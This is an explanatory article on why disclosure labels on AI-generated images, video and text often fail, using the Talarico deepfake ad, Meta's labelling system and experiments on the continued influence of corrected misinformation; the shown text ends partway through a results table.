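# Disclosure labels on AI-generated media: why they often fail and what works better

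## What AI labels are and what has to go right for one to work

An AI label is a notice that AI made or altered an image, video or sound recording. Meta has put such notices on Facebook and Instagram posts since 2024, and the European Union and California have passed laws requiring disclosure. The idea is that people tend to treat a photograph or recording as evidence that something happened, but should stop once they know AI produced it.

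In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the campaign arm of Republicans in the US Senate, released an 85-second online ad against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. An AI-generated Talarico faces the camera and reads out the real Talarico's old posts on transgender issues, race and religion, pausing now and then to admire them. The words "AI GENERATED" are in the bottom right corner for almost the whole ad. Daniel Dale reported for CNN, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, that the words appear for about three seconds near the start, become smaller and fainter for more than a minute while the fake Talarico talks, and return slightly larger for the last five seconds. Hany Farid, a professor of digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, missed them the first time he watched the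 ad.

The ad did have a label, whereas many of that year's US ads disclosed nothing, according to *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026). But it is hard to say what a viewer would have learned from the small two-word label, because it didn't distinguish the real parts of the ad from the invented ones. The fact-checking site PolitiFact established that the posts are real but the clips of Talarico reading them are not. Dale found no evidence that Talarico ever made the admiring remarks between the posts.

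### Labels, watermarks and signed metadata

A visible label is a line of text, an icon or a badge that viewers can see. *Can We Trust AI Labels?*, a guide from the Nigerian media-development organisation CJID, describes two ways of adding one. Creators can declare their own use of AI, as TikTok and YouTube let them do during upload, or the platform can detect some technical sign of AI and add the label without asking. The makers of the Talarico ad instead wrote the words into the picture. Text like this stays in the video when somebody downloads it and posts it elsewhere, but a platform's own label usually disappears.

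A watermark is a pattern of changes to an image's pixels or a recording's sound that is too slight for people to notice but detectable by software. Some methods add the pattern to a finished picture. Stable Signature, which Meta was exploring when The Decoder reported on its labelling plans, adds it while the model generates the image, which makes it harder to disable. Viewers learn nothing from a watermark until a platform or checking tool detects it and displays the result. Journalists also use the word for visible corner text, as in the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026), but that text informs viewers directly, without a detector.

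Content Credentials are signed metadata attached to a file that record how it was made and edited. The technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. The digital signature lets software check who issued the record and whether anyone has tampered with it since. On LinkedIn, according to CJID, clicking a small "CR" badge shows details such as whether the maker used generative AI, which software or camera produced the file, and which organisation issued the credentials. One weakness is that the record is attached to the image rather than built into it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, says in its ruling *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) that users can easily strip the record before they post, and that not every AI tool attaches one. A file without credentials may therefore be a fake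 whose record was removed or an ordinary photograph that never had one.

### Process, harm and fact-checks

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process-based labels, which describe how somebody made the content ("AI-generated"), from harm-based labels, which describe its potential to mislead ("Misleading", "False"). The Talarico disclosure is process-based and accurate, but viewers can't learn from it whether the candidate wrote the posts, which he did, or whether he ever gushed over them.

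Claire Leibowicz, who heads media-integrity work at the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* (2024) that whether media was made with AI is a poor guide to whether it is misleading. Many AI pictures are harmless, and people can deceive without AI. Measuring the amount of AI in a file does not solve this problem. She imagines a fake video of President Biden in which AI supplied only one word, a profanity, which would be enough to misrepresent him.

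In May 2024, Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label, and creators were surprised to find it on pictures they had changed very little, for instance by extending a background. Meta then changed the label to "AI info" to cover both media made with AI and media edited with it, as the company recounts in the Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. The vaguer wording can hardly be wrong, but it gives viewers less information.

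In a fact-check, somebody investigates a particular claim, reaches a verdict and publishes the reasons. A "False" label may then show viewers that verdict. EFCSN (2026), a European network of fact-checking organisations, argued in a comment to the Oversight Board that AI labels and fact-checks should have different thresholds. Fact-checkers have limited time and should spend it on material that is spreading widely or could do serious harm. Software could in theory label AI media at almost no cost per item, but the network said it knows of no technology that does so reliably.

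Meta's system had all of these side by side when the Oversight Board described it in March 2026.

| Notice | What triggers it | Who applies it | Effect on reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Info | AI indicators in an image file, or the poster's own declaration | Software | No automatic reduction |
| High Risk | Signs of digital creation or alteration, plus a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter | Meta's in-house policy staff | No automatic reduction; people who reshare may see a pop-up |
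| High Risk AI | The same, plus reliable signs that AI was the tool | Meta's in-house policy staff | The same |
| Fact-check rating such as "False" or "Altered" | An independent fact-checker's review, outside the US only | Fact-checkers, through Meta | Meta can reduce distribution |

On 2 December 2026, Meta began requiring labels on realistic AI-generated images, video and audio on Facebook and Instagram. It will limit the reach of items that lack one, according to *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Maggie Harrison Dupré, 2026).

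### Eight steps from file to viewer

For a platform's label to change what someone does, a whole sequence of things has to happen:

1. The AI tool, or the person using it, marks the file.
2. The mark survives editing, compression and posting.
3. The platform reads the mark.
4. The platform shows a label.
5. The viewer notices the label.
6. The viewer believes it.
7. The viewer applies it to the claim that the media seems to support.
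8. The viewer acts differently, for example by not sharing the post.

The video in the Oversight Board's ruling never got past the early steps. On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted AI-generated footage of wrecked buildings with text placing the scene in Haifa. The post drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, and Meta's software passed it to fact-checkers, who never reviewed it. At the time, Meta could detect AI metadata automatically only in still images, so a label on a video depended on the poster declaring that it was AI-generated, which a page posing as a news source was not going to do. Meta's policy staff examined the video only after the Board took up the case, and they decided that too much time had passed for a label to matter.

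The Board disagreed and asked Meta, among other things, to use the High Risk labels much more often. Meta replied on 8 May 2026 that it was assessing whether this was feasible, according to *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* by Khaled Mansour, the Board's co-chair.

The Talarico ad skipped the first four steps because its makers put the words on the screen themselves, but it had trouble with the fifth, getting viewers to notice them. Noticing is hard to observe. In Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, a page of transparency figures, a "label view" means that the AI info label loaded on someone's screen, and a "label action" means that someone, for instance, clicked on it. Neither number measures how many people read the label. Placement also affects whether people notice a label. During the 2026 Hungarian election campaign, EFCSN's fact-checkers found many AI posts whose creators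 disclosed the use of AI only at the very end of the caption, where readers who don't click "see more" won't find it.

Believing a label and applying it are separate steps too. A viewer can accept that the Talarico video is synthetic and still come away thinking he is proud of those posts. Farid thought that watching the candidate read them "lands differently" from seeing them as text, even if every post is genuine. Lucie Čejková makes a related complaint in *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, that a platform that labels misleading material instead of removing it leaves verification to its users.

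Modest losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that every step succeeds 80% of the time. After two steps, 64% of cases remain (0.8 × 0.8). After four, 41% remain, and after seven, when the viewer applies the label to the claim, about 21%. The eighth step leaves 17%. Perfecting any one of the first seven steps would raise the 21% to only 26%. If one of the seven worked just 20% of the time and the rest 80%, about 5% of cases would remain after the seventh step, and perfecting one of the others would raise that to less than 7%.

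This arithmetic treats the steps as independent, which they are not. Suppose half of all viewers always notice a label and always believe it, while the other half notice 60% of labels and believe 60% of those they notice. Noticing and believing both average 80%, so multiplication predicts that 64% of viewers will do both, but the true share is 68%. Suppose instead that the half who always notice labels distrust platforms and believe only 60% of the labels they see, while the other half notice only 60% of labels but believe all of those. Both averages are still 80%, but the share who notice and believe falls to 60%.

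More seriously, the early steps are most likely to fail for the items where a label matters most, because someone who means to deceive can pick a tool that adds no mark, strip any metadata and declare nothing. A platform could label 80% of its AI images and still miss nearly all the malicious ones.

### Three aims that people often confuse

Whether a label works depends on its purpose, and advocates of labels have different aims. Some want viewers to know where a piece of media came from, some want fewer people to believe false claims, and others mainly want false material to spread less. The companies that apply the labels haven't settled on a goal either. Leibowicz recalls a March 2024 workshop where several industry participants questioned what the goal of labelling should be.

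Each aim needs its own measurement. Researchers can test whether a label informs people by asking them how the picture was made, and whether it affects belief by asking about the claim, such as whether missiles really destroyed those buildings in Haifa. To measure spread, they have to count shares or views. The same result can be a success for one aim and a failure for another. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that a process-based scheme, which covers harmless media as well as misleading media, might reasonably try to inform viewers without changing what they share. A label that did this would have succeeded, though anyone fighting misinformation would call it a failure.

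Meta's rules show how easily the aims of labelling are confused. A High Risk AI label on the Haifa video would not have automatically reduced its distribution, and some members of the Oversight Board thought a label without that effect was inadequate. The December 2026 rules do link reach to labelling, but the penalty is for omitting the label. A creator who discloses a convincing fake avoids the penalty, and one whom Meta has caught can become eligible for recommendations again by disclosing. This is a sensible way to get more media labelled, but it does much less to limit the spread of falsehoods that carry a label.

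### How to read the studies

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from survey experiments. Wittenberg and colleagues ran one with a standard design in October 2023. Each of 3,223 Americans saw a single social media post containing a misleading AI-generated image, with either no label or one of four labels, assigned at random. Participants said how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated distracting task, and then rated how much they believed the post's central claim on a five-point scale.

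Random assignment matters because labelled and unlabelled posts on a real platform differ in many other ways, including the honesty of the people who post them. When chance decides who sees the label, the groups are alike on average, so a difference in belief that is too large to be luck must come from the label. The people who saw no label are the control group, and they are needed to estimate how many participants would have doubted the picture anyway. The researchers also preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. This guards against testing many outcomes and reporting only the one that came out well.

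Studies use different scales, so researchers often express an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the SD. Wittenberg and colleagues found that the four labels, taken together, lowered belief by 0.21 SD. On a five-point scale with an SD of 1.2 points, a plausible figure, that would be a drop of about a quarter of a point. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a label believed the claim about as much as someone at the 42nd percentile of the control group, compared with the 50th if labels had no effect. By a common rule of thumb in psychology, 0.2 SD is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

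The researchers also gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.29 SD, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit their data. The range excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant, meaning it is unlikely to be a fluke. Significance doesn't show that the effect is large, because with thousands of participants even tiny differences can be significant.

In the same experiment, labels reduced people's stated likelihood of sharing the post by 0.15 standard deviations. This is weaker evidence than a count of what people shared on a real platform, because ticking "unlikely" in a survey has no consequences and no friends are there to be amused or impressed.

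Survey experiments also guarantee that the first four steps succeed, because they show the label to people who have agreed to answer questions about the post. Suppose that a label lowers belief by 0.21 SD wherever it appears, but that only three in ten AI-generated posts have one (again an invented figure). The average reduction across all AI-generated posts is then about 0.06 SD. Even that assumes labels don't change how people judge the unlabeled posts, but seeing labels on some posts in a feed may make the rest look more genuine.

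## Laboratory studies: people use what they have been told is fake

Psychologists studied the seventh of those steps, applying a correction to the claim it concerns, long before anyone proposed AI labels. In their laboratory experiments, every participant reads the correction and the researchers usually check who remembers it, so a failure to notice it is unlikely to explain the results. The experiments also include people who never receive the false information, a group that many label studies leave out. Comparing labelled posts with unlabelled ones shows how much belief a label removes, but researchers need this group to measure how much belief the labelled fake still produces.

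### The warehouse fire

In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave American students a booklet of short messages about a warehouse fire. One message suggested that a short circuit in the wiring of a closet might have started the fire. Some students then read that somebody had carelessly stored volatile, flammable materials in the closet and, later, that the closet had been empty. The control group read that the closet was empty and nothing about flammable materials. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but when they explained the fire, the students who had read the retracted message drew on the idea of flammable materials more than the control group did. The difference was 1.52 standard deviations, according to Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*. Psychologists use the term "continued influence effect" for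 people's tendency to go on relying on information after they have learned and accepted that it is false.

Laurent and colleagues translated the story into French and repeated the experiment online with 44 people. For each of six questions about the fire, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which fitted the retracted message about paint cans and gas cylinders. That answer received an average of 21.7 of a possible 60 points from people who had read the message and 15.8 from the control group, a difference of 0.69 SD. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.08 (almost no effect) to 1.29 (a very large one). People who had never read about paint or gas still gave those answers more than a quarter of their points, presumably because a closet with faulty wiring is a reasonable guess anyway. The retracted message can therefore explain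 only the 5.9-point difference between the groups.

The choice of control group can make results hard to interpret. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2019) also used the warehouse story. In two of its experiments, as Laurent and colleagues describe them, the control group read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas cylinders had been empty. Both groups then mentioned paint and gas about equally often. Connor Desai and Reimers thought that merely reading about these things had influenced the control group. Laurent and colleagues point out that the correction may instead have worked.

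### Why a correction leaves something behind

Psychologists have two main explanations, and both could be true. One is that people build a connected account of what happened and why, and a retraction leaves a gap in it. Paint and gas cylinders explain why a warehouse would explode, and readers who learn that the closet was empty are left without a cause. People find that uncomfortable, so they keep the discredited cause. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) reported an early experiment in which readers kept using a discredited detail if it had supplied a cause, but did not use the same content when the text mentioned it only in passing.

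The other explanation is that people fail to recall the retraction. They have both the claim and its retraction in memory, but the claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling the retraction takes effort. Someone who doesn't make the effort will reason from the claim alone.

Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested these ideas with 435 participants. Their fictitious news report described a waterworks that had shut down because of dead fish in the water. It accused a company of dumping toxic chemicals, then retracted the accusation. Each statement came from either a credible journalist or an unreliable blogger. Some participants learned about the source just before each statement and others only afterwards, but everyone knew it well before the final questions. If people's difficulty is with retrieval, knowing the source should help in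 both cases, because they have that knowledge when they make their judgement. If the difficulty is with the mental model, the knowledge should help only when it comes first, while people are still fitting the claim into their account of events.

Knowing about the sources helped only when participants knew in advance. On the researchers' standardised scale, the accuser's credibility then had an effect of 0.35 on later agreement with the accusation, compared with 0.03 when participants found out afterwards. For the credibility of the person who retracted the accusation, the effects were −0.32 and −0.05. This is good evidence that much of the problem arises as people take a claim in, but it isn't conclusive, because participants who learned about the sources late may have failed to recall them at the end. The experiment is also less informative about the supposed gap, because the researchers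 varied the sources but not whether the story was missing a cause.

The result suggests a problem with labels that arrive late. A label on the Haifa footage would have come after most of its eventual viewers had presumably formed their picture of events.

Accusations against people may also linger because readers draw wider conclusions from a false claim, for instance about the accused person's character, as van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*. Somebody who reads about a fraud may decide that the alleged fraudster is greedy, and a correction that withdraws the fraud claim doesn't mention greed.

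If people keep using a discredited claim partly because rejecting it leaves a gap in their understanding of what happened, an alternative explanation should help. Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, using two comparison groups, one that read a false claim without any correction and another that never read the claim. An alternative explanation made people less likely to rely on the discredited one. Hey and colleagues, reviewing this and similar work, note that an alternative often weakens the false claim's influence without removing it. AI labels don't normally supply one. Someone who reads "AI-generated" on the Haifa video learns that the wrecked buildings are synthetic, but not whether missiles hit the city that day or what the damage really looked like.

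### How much influence remains on average

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give very different estimates of how much misinformation still influences people after it has been corrected. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants and found that misinformation retained an effect of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations (SD) after correction. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of −0.05, equivalent to roughly 0.1 SD and only just statistically significant. Both papers estimated the influence that remains after a correction, so most of the difference must come from which experiments they included and how they calculated the effects.

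Researchers also disagree about how well corrections work. In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2023) combined 205 effects from 74 reports and concluded that attempts to correct false scientific claims did not, on average, succeed. Butler and colleagues responded that such corrections are effective, and Chan and Albarracín defended their work in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025).

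For AI labels, the differences between types of correction are more useful than the overall average. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found that advance warnings had an effect of about 0.3 SD on belief in misinformation, compared with about 0.8 SD for rebuttals (converted from correlations of 0.16 and 0.38). A label on a video is more like an advance warning than a rebuttal. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a co-author of *Debunking*, told the Association for Psychological Science in *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation* that simply stating that something is false is "largely ineffective". Walter and Murphy also found that corrections worked much better on misinformation invented by researchers (a correlation of 0.48) than on real falsehoods in circulation (0.14). Laboratory studies mostly use invented stories, so they may overstate how well corrections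 work elsewhere.

Walter and Tukachinsky add that corrections work less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people have heard it several times, or when the correction is delayed. People tend to treat video as a credible source, and many viewers see a viral clip more than once.

### A confession that never happened

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, applied this kind of experiment to deepfakes, realistic AI-made videos of people appearing to do or say things they never did. They made their own videos so that no participant could have seen them before. For two of their three experiments, an actor played John Carter, a fictional local government official, and face-swapping software replaced the actor's face with another man's. In the 60-second video, which looks like hidden-camera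 footage from a bar, Carter admits taking a bribe.

The control group watched the original performance, which showed the same man in the same bar, but noise from a slot machine covered his confession. Other participants watched the deepfake after a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video" and a short definition of the term. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"). Clark and Lewandowsky labelled the midpoint "impossible to say", the sensible answer for anyone without evidence.

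The first experiment, in November 2022, had 175 American participants. The control group's average rating was −0.40, close to the midpoint. Participants who saw the deepfake with a warning averaged 0.87, near "maybe yes", a difference of 0.96 SD. The researchers asked people to explain their answers. Of the 75 warned participants, 40 thought Carter guilty and gave the video's content as a reason. Only ten gave the warning as their sole reason for answering "not guilty" or "impossible to say". Warned participants also rated Carter less suitable for public office than the control group did.

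After watching, 52 of the 75 people who had been warned agreed that the video was a deepfake, yet 28 of those 52 (53.8%) judged Carter guilty based on what he says in it. In the control group, 12% judged him guilty from the video.

In their second experiment, in April 2023, Clark and Lewandowsky divided 275 Americans among seven groups. Three groups saw the deepfake and three saw the unedited performance, which here counts as the genuine video. For each video, one group received no warning, one received the specific warning, and one received a generic warning that asked viewers to be aware that deepfakes exist. The seventh group was the control.

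| Warning | Deepfake: average guilt rating | Deepfake: judged Carter guilty from the video | Genuine video: average guilt rating | Genuine video: judged Carter guilty from the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 86.5% | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| Generic | 0.73 | 62.5% | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Specific | 0.62 | 47.1% | 1.29 | 65.8% |

The control group's average guilt rating was −0.29, and 10.4% of its members judged Carter guilty from the video. Compared with this group, the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 with the specific warning, so the warning removed about 63% of the effect. That percentage is rough because each group had between 34 and 48 people. The confidence interval for the remaining effect runs from 0.14 to 1.05 SD.

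The generic warning did not make people more likely to think the deepfake was fake, but it reduced the guilt rating almost as much as the specific warning did. Both warnings also reduced belief in the genuine confession, although the specific warning was false when Clark and Lewandowsky attached it to that video. A guilty politician would benefit from a warning that makes people doubt a real confession, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against generic warnings altogether.

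A third experiment, in September 2024, used a fake video in which a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confesses to her followers that somebody saw her eating meat. Generative AI produced the video from a three-minute recording of an actress. Of the British participants who saw it without a warning, 87.5% believed the confession because of the video, compared with 56% of those who saw a specific warning. Thirty of the 50 warned participants accepted that the video was fake, but 15 of those 30 still relied on it.

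In all three experiments, most of the people who accepted that the deepfake was fake pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect. In the third, 80% did so and only 20% mentioned the warning. They seem to have treated the warning as a prompt to inspect the video, which is a risky way to check. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) reports that when viewers were told at least one of five videos was a deepfake, only 21.6% picked out the fake without also choosing a real video.

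### Other explanations for the guilt ratings

Some of the people who accepted the warning but still judged Carter guilty may have been reasoning consistently, because Clark and Lewandowsky grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 60% chance that the Carter video is fake. If it is real, Carter is almost certainly guilty, say 95%. If it is fake, the viewer has learned nothing and might put the chance of guilt at 30%, since the control group leaned slightly towards innocence. The overall chance of guilt is then 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.30, or 56%, so this viewer can answer "maybe yes" to both questions without contradiction. Someone 95% sure that the video is fake would arrive at about 33%, which would make a "guilty" answer much harder to defend.

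Doubt of this sort can't explain everything, however. If it did, people who thought the video was real would have given much higher guilt ratings than people who thought it was fake. In the first experiment, people who accepted the warning averaged 0.87, the same as the whole warned group, so those who didn't accept it must also have averaged about 0.87. Belief in the warning did make a visible difference in the vegan experiment, where people who accepted it averaged 0.67, which implies roughly 1.6 for the rest. A comparison limited to people who were "definitely" sure the video was fake would be more informative, although with samples this small there might be few of them.

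Looking only at people who believed the warning also undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because those people may differ from the control group in other ways. For example, people who tend to answer "yes" to whatever a questionnaire asks would be overrepresented among those who agreed that the video was a deepfake, and they would also be more likely to agree that Carter was guilty. The bias could run the other way if people convinced of his guilt were reluctant to call the video fake. In the second experiment, another problem is that 19 of the 47 people in this analysis came from the generic-warning group and had never read that this particular video was fake.

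The attention check could also have inflated the results. To stay in the first two experiments, viewers of the confession had to remember where Carter said he had hidden the money, a detail from the last few seconds. Someone who read the warning, decided the video was worthless and stopped listening would probably have failed the check and been excluded. The warned deepfake group was the smallest in all three experiments. That could be chance, or the check may have removed the people on whom the warning worked best.

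Another limitation is that participants were judging an invented man, John Carter, on the basis of an invented recording that was a fake within the story. Some may have treated the confession as the part of the plot that told them what Carter had done. Clark and Lewandowsky note that filmgoers condemn characters for crimes they know are fictional, and take this as a reason to think people can make ordinary moral judgements about invented characters. It is also a reason to suspect that some participants were following a story instead of weighing evidence, which the researchers concede they can't rule out. Nobody's written explanation suggested confusion about the story within a story, but people who hadn't noticed the structure would be unlikely to mention it.

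Viewers might take a warning about a real politician more seriously, because a wrong judgement has consequences for a living person, or they might resist it more, because they already have opinions about the politician. Walter and Murphy's figures for real and invented misinformation suggest more resistance, though they cover corrections in general, not deepfakes.

The vegan experiment had no control group, so it can show that a warning reduces belief, but not how much of the remaining belief comes from the video. Clark and Lewandowsky compare the warned group's average of 1.04 with zero, the "impossible to say" answer. But people who had never heard the confession might not have answered zero. The question "Do you believe that vegan influencer Amelia Palmer was seen eating a burger?" already suggests that somebody accused her, and viewers may have their own ideas about how strictly influencers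 keep to their diets. The first two experiments are much stronger evidence on this point.

### A fake witness with a bad reputation

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, avoided several of these problems. Each of their two experiments had 1,250 British participants, about 250 per group, and the analysis included all of them. Distracting questions made it harder for participants to guess the purpose of the experiments. The team included Clark and Lewandowsky, so this isn't an independent replication.

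Participants first read a 399-word briefing about a fictional hit-and-run. It included an account from a witness who saw a white car speed away, a statement about the victim's injuries, and comments on road safety by a local politician, Christian Whittaker. The control group read only the briefing. The others then watched a deepfake of about 54 seconds in which a woman on a podcast says she saw Whittaker at the wheel. Half of them first saw a warning, shown on its own for at least five seconds, that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely to be false.

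The deepfake raised guilt scores, and the warning reduced them substantially, but not to the control group's level. Clark and Lewandowsky found the same partial effect, but this study had much larger groups, did without the attention check, and used a different sort of fake, in which a woman accuses someone else instead of confessing.

Spearing and colleagues had hoped to make the warning stronger by making the witness less credible. In the first experiment she spoke with either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research had found that listeners often give less credit to foreign accents. But participants gave slightly higher guilt ratings after the Indian-accented version and thought it less likely to be fake. The researchers suspect that British listeners could hear the flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when the accent was their own. As tentative support, among people who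 saw no warning, suspecting a fake was linked to lower guilt ratings when the accent was British, but not clearly when it was Indian. The warning worked about equally well with either accent.

The second experiment attacked the witness's credibility more bluntly. Before the podcast clip, a voiceover introduced her either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. This time the attack reduced guilt ratings, and it explained more of the variation in them than the warning did (about 10% against 6%). But it didn't make the warning more effective. The warning reduced guilt ratings considerably when the witness was a doctor and only a little when she was a fraudster, probably because viewers had already discounted much of what the fraudster said. Together, the warning and the bad reputation cut the deepfake's effect by only about half, compared with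 an unwarned video of the doctor.

If viewers fully accept that a video is fake, it shouldn't matter to them whether the person in it is a respected doctor or a fraudster, because that person never said the words. The woman's reputation mattered less to people who had seen the warning, which suggests that some of them reasoned this way. But not all of them did, or not completely, because viewers with both reasons to dismiss the video still gave higher guilt ratings than the control group.

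The missing cause may help explain this. The briefing describes a crime without naming a culprit, and the deepfake supplies one. A warning that discredits the accusation leaves open the question of who was driving, and Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants went back to Whittaker because they had no other suspect. *Did he or didn’t he?* (2025) instead tested impressions of a person. Participants read 27 statements about a man named John, one of which described an affair with his best friend's wife, and some later read a retraction. The other statements didn't pose a mystery that the affair would solve, and the paper's subtitle reports mixed evidence for continued influence.

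The warning's wording, "likely to be false", also left some room for doubt. It is a realistic phrase for a platform to use, but a careful reader could reasonably keep a little belief in the accusation, so some of the remaining influence may reflect a fair reading of the warning. In other respects the warning was much stronger than an ordinary AI label. It filled the screen before the video, explained what a deepfake is and drew a conclusion about the content, none of which Meta's "AI info" does. Spearing and colleagues tested something closer to a harm-based label than to a process-based one, and they made it hard to miss.

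An older study, *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, 2010), gave people a detailed explanation of the continued influence effect, the tendency to keep relying on information after it has been retracted, before they read a story. Even with this warning, they still relied on the retracted information to some extent, though less than people who had not been warned.

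### When the label changes nothing

People often fail to apply a label to a fake confession, and *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) found what looks like the same failure with AI-written text. In July 2024 the researchers asked 1,601 Americans for their views on one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes or allowing research into geoengineering. Participants then read a message in favour of the policy and gave their views again. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, using evidence and expert endorsements, and the researchers edited them only to correct factual errors. A third of participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, another third that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label.

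Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed support by only 0.11 points, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so if the label weakened the message, it probably did so by less than two points. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed that AI had written the message, so these results can't be explained by people ignoring or disbelieving the label.

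The 9.74 points may not be entirely the effect of the messages, because no group gave its views twice without reading one. Some participants may have changed their answers because they thought the researchers wanted them to. That wouldn't affect the comparison between labels, since it applies to all three groups alike. The wording of the label might affect it, because Gallegos and colleagues described the author as an "expert AI model", which is more flattering than any platform's label. They also chose policies on which few people hold strong views, to give the messages the best chance of changing minds.

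### Evidence and argument

Clark and Lewandowsky place their result in a growing body of evidence that transparency doesn't cancel the influence of AI content, citing studies in which warnings failed to weaken targeted political messages or advice from a language model. The policy messages don't clearly belong with these studies. A label that leaves people's minds unchanged has failed only if they had a reason to change them, and learning that AI wrote an argument often doesn't give them one.

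A genuine recording of a confession is evidence because a camera in a bar can capture a man confessing only if he does so. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that Carter took a bribe, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that a genuine recorded confession is 50 times as likely from a guilty man as from an innocent one. The viewer should multiply the odds by 50, which gives 50 to 4, or a 93% chance of guilt. A forger can make the same video whether Carter is guilty or innocent, so the fake is equally likely in either case and the viewer should stay at 20%. Clark and Lewandowsky write that a known fake has "no evidential connection to reality". In practice a fake might carry a little information, for instance if forgers tended to target officials whom people already suspected, but the participants had no reason to think so.

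An argument works differently because readers can examine it for themselves. For example, someone might argue that college athletes should be paid because they bring in a lot of money, and other people who bring in money for an institution get paid. If the premises are true and the conclusion follows, a reader has as good a reason to accept the argument from a language model as from a professor. Gallegos and colleagues similarly suggest that logical, fact-based writing is broadly credible whatever its source.

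This defence of the readers has a limit, because few arguments rest on logic alone. The policy messages also contained evidence and expert endorsements, which most readers would have taken on trust. Language models sometimes invent facts, so a label ought to make readers somewhat more careful about an unfamiliar statistic. The researchers had corrected the factual errors in advance, so trust did no harm here, but participants didn't know about the corrections. Their behaviour is equally consistent with judging the arguments on their merits and with paying no attention to the author. Researchers could test which explanation is right by putting false statistics in some of the messages and seeing whether the AI label made people more suspicious of them.

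Political media often combine evidence and argument, as in the Talarico ad. A viewer who thinks less of Talarico because of the old posts is responding to real evidence, unlike one who thinks less of him because the figure on screen admires them. Researchers who measured only his approval rating, with and without the label, couldn't tell these viewers apart.

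## Survey experiments: how the wording of a label changes belief and sharing

Platform labels are usually much shorter than the warnings in the deepfake experiments, and "AI-generated", "Manipulated" and "False" give viewers quite different reasons for doubt. The best evidence on which words to choose comes from two preregistered experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, one in October 2023 and a larger one that December, with 7,579 American participants in total.

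### Two experiments with real fakes

All the images had already circulated online, and journalists or fact-checkers had identified them as both AI-made and misleading. One post suggested that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism, another that Donald Trump had confronted New York police officers during an arrest. The researchers used 14 posts in October and 29 in December, so the results don't depend on one or two unusual images. For ethical reasons they left out posts about active international conflicts and serious allegations of misconduct, so the experiments didn't test anything like the Haifa footage or John Carter's confession.

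The wording of the four October labels drew on policy language and on labels that platforms already used. "AI-Generated" came with a line stating that the post contained media generated using artificial intelligence. "Artificial" referred to edited or digitally altered content, and "Manipulated" to altered, manipulated or fabricated media. "False" mentioned a review by independent fact-checkers.

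These labels differ in several ways at once. Someone who doubted a post marked "False" may have responded to the word or to the fact-checkers behind it. So for the December experiment, the researchers built labels from two parts. A process cue described the image as "generated using artificial intelligence" or as "edited or digitally altered", and a harm cue warned that it "could mislead people". Participants saw one cue, a process cue with the harm cue, or no label, which made six versions of each post.

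The table shows how much each label changed belief in the post's claim, compared with no label. Entries marked "about" were calculated from the averages in the paper.

| Experiment | Label | Change in belief, in SD (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| October | "AI-Generated" | −0.14 (−0.24 to −0.03) |
| October | "Artificial" | about −0.20 |
| October | "Manipulated" | −0.27 (−0.37 to −0.16) |
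| October | "False" | −0.23 (−0.33 to −0.12) |
| December | AI-generated | about −0.23 |
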